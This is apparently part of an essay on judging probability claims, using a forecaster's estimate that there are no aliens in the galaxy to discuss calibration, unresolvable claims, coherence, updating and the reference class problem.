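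Gross overconfidence is much easier to catch. Someone who claims certainty but is wrong a quarter of the time, as the officials were, has a 0.3% chance of getting through 20 claims without a mistake. A record can therefore show quite quickly that a person shouldn't be saying "99.9%", but it can hardly ever show that the number is justified. Anyone who wants to defend such a number has to defend the argument behind it, as the physicists did with white dwarfs.

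### Grading a claim that may never resolve

We may never learn whether Nora was right that there are no aliens in the galaxy. Finding aliens would prove her wrong, but her claim can never be proved right because no search will cover every star.

Scoring only the settled claims would distort her record. Suppose she makes 100 such denials at 90%, is perfectly calibrated, and people eventually find all ten of the things she was wrong about. The other 90 questions stay open, so she will have been wrong on all ten of the settled ones. Tournaments avoid this by setting deadlines. "Astronomers will not announce a confirmed signal by the end of 2040" will be true or false on 1 January 2041, though it is a different claim from the one about the galaxy.

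Her record on other questions is some guide. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which followed 743 of the Good Judgment forecasters over two years, found that their skill was surprisingly consistent. But the record has to come from questions that were hard in the same way. Nora could say "it isn't aliens" about every odd radio signal for 30 years and be right every time without knowing anything about the signals. Like Ann's, her forecasts would be well calibrated but have no resolution.

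Even a good record on hard questions may not carry over to questions about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurate people in the 2022 tournament were on the resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. People's accuracy so far therefore didn't help anyone decide which side to believe about the long term. That could change, since only 38 questions have resolved and the next batch is due in 2030. For now, it is a reason not to defer to a superforecaster about aliens just because she forecast elections well.

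Nora can also make related predictions whose outcomes will be known. She gives aliens a 5% chance of existing. Suppose Sam gives them 50%, and both agree that a new survey has a 10% chance of finding aliens if there are any. Then Nora must give the survey a 0.5% chance of success, and Sam must give it 5%. Success would multiply the odds of Sam's view relative to Nora's by ten, while failure, which both expect, would multiply the odds in Nora's favor by only about 1.05.

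They would do better to make predictions that test their reasons. Nora's main reason is that nobody has settled the galaxy, which is weak evidence unless travel between the stars is feasible. She and Sam could each say how likely it is that engineers will get a probe to 1% of the speed of light by 2060. If her forecasts about such things keep proving too optimistic, her 95% has a weaker basis than she thought, and they can learn this without searching another star.

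Coherence is easier to check because doing so requires no facts about aliens. Nora can't give 5% to "there is another civilisation in the galaxy" and 8% to "there is one within 1,000 light-years". Nor can her credences in a claim and its denial add up to more than 100%, although people often break this rule. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* describes an experiment that asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, so they may lean towards aliens when asked "are there aliens?" and away from them when asked "are we alone?"

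This kind of incoherence worsens a Brier score whatever the truth is. Suppose Sam gives 60% to "there are aliens" and 50% to "there are none". His two scores add up to 0.41 if there are aliens and 0.61 if there aren't. Had he said 55% and 45%, the totals would have been 0.405 and 0.605. Lower scores are better, so he can be sure of improving his total without knowing anything more about the galaxy.

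A coherent person can still be badly wrong, as a careful believer in a flat earth would be, so it also matters how Nora responds to new evidence. The superforecasters revised their forecasts far more often than other people did, and *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* found that people who updated more often tended to be more accurate. Nora said in advance that she would drop to about 50% if travel between stars turned out to be impossible. If physicists showed that it is impossible and she stayed at 95%, Sam could mark her down without knowing whether aliens exist.

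Her credence today should be a weighted average of the credences she might have after the next survey, so if she expects to be at 97% next year whatever happens, she should be at 97% now. A person whose credence moves in the same direction year after year, in response to news that everyone expected, probably started with the wrong credence.

### Does a one-off claim have a probability?

Some people think this effort is misplaced because a claim like Nora's has no correct probability. If an urn contains 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone can check this by drawing repeatedly. Nobody can check Nora's 95% by drawing galaxies in the same way. On this view, she made the number up, and it seems less silly than 95.11782% only because she is used to round figures.

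A more careful version of the objection is that Nora's claim belongs to many classes of similar cases, and one has to choose a class to get a frequency. It is a denial that something exists, a claim about life in unexplored places, and a claim about something people have looked for and not found. Each class would give a different frequency, if anyone could count the cases, and nothing determines which is the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It also arises in the woodpecker case, since the error rate for all extinction claims is a poor guide to a claim about a large bird in a country full of birdwatchers.

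The problem isn't limited to one-off claims. An insurer who works out the chance that a 50-year-old smoker in Leeds will die this year also has to choose among the classes of smokers, 50-year-olds and people in Leeds, and this smoker's death or survival this year is also a single event. If having several possible classes made a probability meaningless, insurers' figures would be meaningless too. The insurer has plenty of data about each class and Nora doesn't, which is a reason to trust her number less.

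Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues that percentages are just a clearer vocabulary, with a hundred words, for the degrees of likelihood we already describe in ordinary language. Everyone accepts that a team of engineers may say people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. People are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but not to the same degree, and the phrase "very unlikely" doesn't show the difference.

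He also denies that a probability has to show how much the person giving it knows. A plain "no" doesn't show this either. It is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, which many good studies have tested, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has tested. In conversation, people can ask how much evidence is behind an answer, but readers of an intelligence estimate usually can't, which is why the American and climate scales report confidence separately.

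His best argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters. Suppose they say a president has a 17% chance of being impeached. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters arrive at similar numbers, the number changes when relevant news comes in, and an oil trader who relies on it will make more money than one who picks a number at random. If someone still insists that it isn't a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it in exactly the same way.

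This answers the objection for questions like impeachment. The claims to which the same forecaster gave 17% even form a comparison class. But it doesn't fully answer the objection for Nora's claim. Nobody has a track record of forecasts about alien life in galaxies, good forecasters disagree wildly about it, and no trader will ever profit from the right figure. Her 95% does describe how sure she is, as the two tickets showed, and it can be incoherent, or she can be slow to revise it when evidence comes in. An objector can accept all that and still doubt that the figure reflects anything beyond Nora's own confidence. She has to rely on her argument about settlement to answer that doubt.

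Alexander is less convincing when he says that someone who knew nothing about a question should give it 50%. Asked whether there are aliens, such a person would give each answer 50%. Asked whether the galaxy contains no other life, microbes only, or civilisations, they would by the same reasoning give each answer 33%. Rewording the question has lowered the chance of no aliens from 50% to 33%. His further point, that hardly anyone really knows nothing about such questions, is a better reply.

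People who refuse to give a number still have to make decisions. The £10 million radio search from the section on the bus slogan was worth paying for if the chance of aliens was above 1%. A committee member may say that the existence of aliens has no probability. But if she accepts the other figures and votes against the search as not worth the money, she is treating the chance as below 1%, and Sam can ask her why.
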